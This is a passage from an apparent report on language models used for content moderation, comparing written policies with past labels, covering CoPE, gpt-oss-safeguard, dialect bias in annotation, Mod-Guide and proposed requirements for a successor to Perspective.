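Majumdar and colleagues directly compared written rules with past verdicts. They gave models about 3,000 words of Bluesky's policy, including definitions, principles and detailed rules, in one test, and posts that Bluesky had already labelled in another, with ten posts for each label and ten safe posts. The table shows results on random posts, scored by a measure that combines precision and recall. For past verdicts, it shows the results from using the most typical examples of each label, which generally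 worked best.

| Model | Written policy | Past decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 | 0.60 | 0.59 |
| Gemma 4 | 0.52 | 0.47 |
| GPT-5.6 | 0.41 | 0.42 |

Bluesky's own system scored 0.22. The published rates imply that this test contained only about 24 harmful posts, so the small differences between the two columns mean little.

The choice did affect which mistakes some models made. With past decisions, Gemma found 92% of the harmful posts instead of 67%, but the share of its flags that were correct fell from 42% to 31%. Even Gemini with the written policy was wrong about nearly half of the random posts it flagged, so it wrongly flagged roughly 13 of every 1,000 random posts. Bluesky's system made no false flags in this sample, but it missed most of the harmful posts.

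A platform can change written rules without collecting new labels. When Meta relaxed its rule on "shaheed", for example, a model that follows a written policy might have needed only a new paragraph. The written policy also took less computation in this test, because the model didn't have to process dozens of example posts, many with images, for every decision.

### Do written rules escape the old labels?

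CoPE, an open model released by the start-up Zentropi, was built to follow whatever policy a moderator supplies. Chakrabarti, Willner and colleagues (2025) describe in *CoPE* how it was trained on contradictory policies, so the same post might count as hate speech under a strict policy and be acceptable under a permissive one. A model that memorised which posts usually get removed would often be wrong, so CoPE had to learn to use the policy.

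On the team's own hate speech test, CoPE scored 91% on the combined measure and GPT-4o scored 87%. CoPE found more of the hateful posts, but 11% of its flags were wrong, compared with 3% of GPT-4o's. On an outside dataset, both models scored 84%.

CoPE avoids copying one platform's past decisions, but the labels it learned from could still be biased. A tool powered by GPT-4 labeled each post under two differently worded versions of the same policy, and people mainly checked the posts where the two labels differed. If the tool mislabeled a friendly AAE post both times, the mistake could enter the training data unchecked. The team's own test labels came from the same process, so they could contain the same mistakes. Chakrabarti and colleagues acknowledge that CoPE can inherit bias from its training and from Gemma 2, the model they built it on. They tested it only in English and didn't check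 whether it treats demographic groups equally.

OpenAI's open models for applying written policies also depend on earlier judgements. *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) says that the company developed the method by rewarding a model for matching human experts' correct verdicts, and that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good labels can still perform better. Maginative's *OpenAI Releases Open-Weight Safety Models That Rewrite Policy Rules on the Fly* reports that the larger model scored 46.3% on a test that gave it several policies at once, against 43.2% for GPT-5. A text counted as correct only if the model got every policy right, so the larger model made at least one mistake on more than half of the texts.

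Earlier training can also make a model worse at following new rules. Majumdar and colleagues tested Llama Guard 4, which Meta had trained to apply a fixed set of safety categories. Giving the model Bluesky's policy raised its score on random posts from 0.14 to 0.24, but the general-purpose model it was based on scored 0.44 with the same policy.

*Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation* (Törnberg, 2026) provides the most direct evidence that dialect bias survives in models that work from prompts. Törnberg wrote 20 pairs of messages with the same content, one in standard American English and one in African American English (AAE), and had 19 language models annotate them. Eighteen models labeled the AAE versions toxic more often, and the average gap across all 19 was about nine percentage points. All 19 labeled the AAE versions as expressing anger more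 often, by an average of about 15 points.

The content was the same in each pair, so real differences in what people post can't explain the gap. But the models answered short yes-or-no questions without a detailed policy. The study also can't show whether the models learned the association from abuse labels or from ordinary web text. The obvious next test is to repeat the study with a full policy that explains how to treat dialect. Until then, it is reasonable to expect written rules to reduce this bias but not remove it.

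Better instructions have reduced a related error, in which language models mistake counterspeech for the speech it answers. Bernard describes research by Kristina Gligorić and colleagues, who found that models typically made this error in at least 15–20% of cases. Asking the models to reason step by step substantially reduced these mistakes. That might help the woman who repeated an insult to condemn it, provided the model is also given the insult she was answering.

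### Explanations from minority communities

Models classify some insensitive speech as harmless because they lack information about the history behind it. For *Mod-Guide*, Das, Alam and colleagues (2026) worked with 22 members of Bangladesh's Hindu minority and the Chakma, an Indigenous people. The participants collected 132 examples of speech they found insensitive and explained why. Mod-Guide searches this collection for passages related to a submitted text and gives both to GPT-4. This can add local knowledge without retraining the model.

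In one case, a member of the Bengali majority told people who wanted the army to leave the hills that they didn't know what they were talking about. Many Chakma live in those hills, where the army's presence has long been a grievance. Without the community's explanations, GPT-4 classified the remark as neither hurtful nor insensitive. With them, it classified the remark as potentially dismissive and suggested a more respectful wording. An expert on Indigenous rights found the second answer more accurate. In another case, GPT-4 flagged an offensive term for ethnic minorities both with and without the explanations, but it never flagged a vulgar insult aimed at Indigenous women.

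These examples are encouraging but weak evidence of how well Mod-Guide would work on new posts. The researchers tested it on examples from the same collection it searches, so it could often find an explanation of the very text it was judging. Only two experts checked its accuracy, on ten posts. Another 15 people chose which style of feedback they found most useful, which doesn't measure errors.

Mod-Guide also mainly addresses missed harm. Its collection contains no separate set of acceptable posts, so it could make a model too quick to object. The remark about the army was also a political opinion that many people would want a platform to leave up. Mod-Guide suggested a new wording to the author, which is easier to defend than removing the post.

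### What should replace Perspective

The closure of Perspective gives researchers a chance to change how they build and control tools like it. Hartmann and colleagues propose ten requirements for a successor, three of which address problems that made Perspective's biases hard to find or explain.

| Requirement | Problem it addresses | What it leaves unsolved |
|---|---|---|
| A permanent version number for each model and dataset | Scores changed when Jigsaw retrained Perspective | An unchanged model keeps making the same mistakes |
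| Public records of the annotators, their instructions and the training text | Outsiders couldn't trace the cause of a bias | Someone still has to correct the labels |
| Independence from the models it grades | Researchers used Perspective both to filter training text and to grade the results | Separate tools trained on the same labels can share errors |

The other requirements include reporting accuracy separately for each language, defining toxicity with the people most affected, and publishing the results of regular audits. Hartmann and colleagues haven't built or tested a tool that meets all ten, but parts of the plan already work elsewhere. EleutherAI, a research group, assigns version numbers to the tests in its software for evaluating language models and records any change that would affect results. In 2022 Meta handed Dynabench, a platform for testing AI, to the non-profit MLCommons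 instead of closing it.

Openness puts privacy at risk. To distinguish counterspeech from abuse, a tool may need data on who wrote a post, whom it addressed and what came before it. Researchers also need information about the annotators to trace a bias in the labels. If a dataset had only one Chakma annotator, publishing ethnicity beside every answer could expose that person's judgements to anyone who knew who had taken part.

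Hartmann and colleagues reduced this risk in their own archive of Perspective scores by publishing identifiers for the posts instead of the text, but researchers can't check a score once the original post has disappeared. A successor could publish totals for large groups and let only approved auditors see individual answers. Totals for very small communities could still identify people, so outsiders would find it hardest to check the labels for some of the groups for which classifiers work worst.
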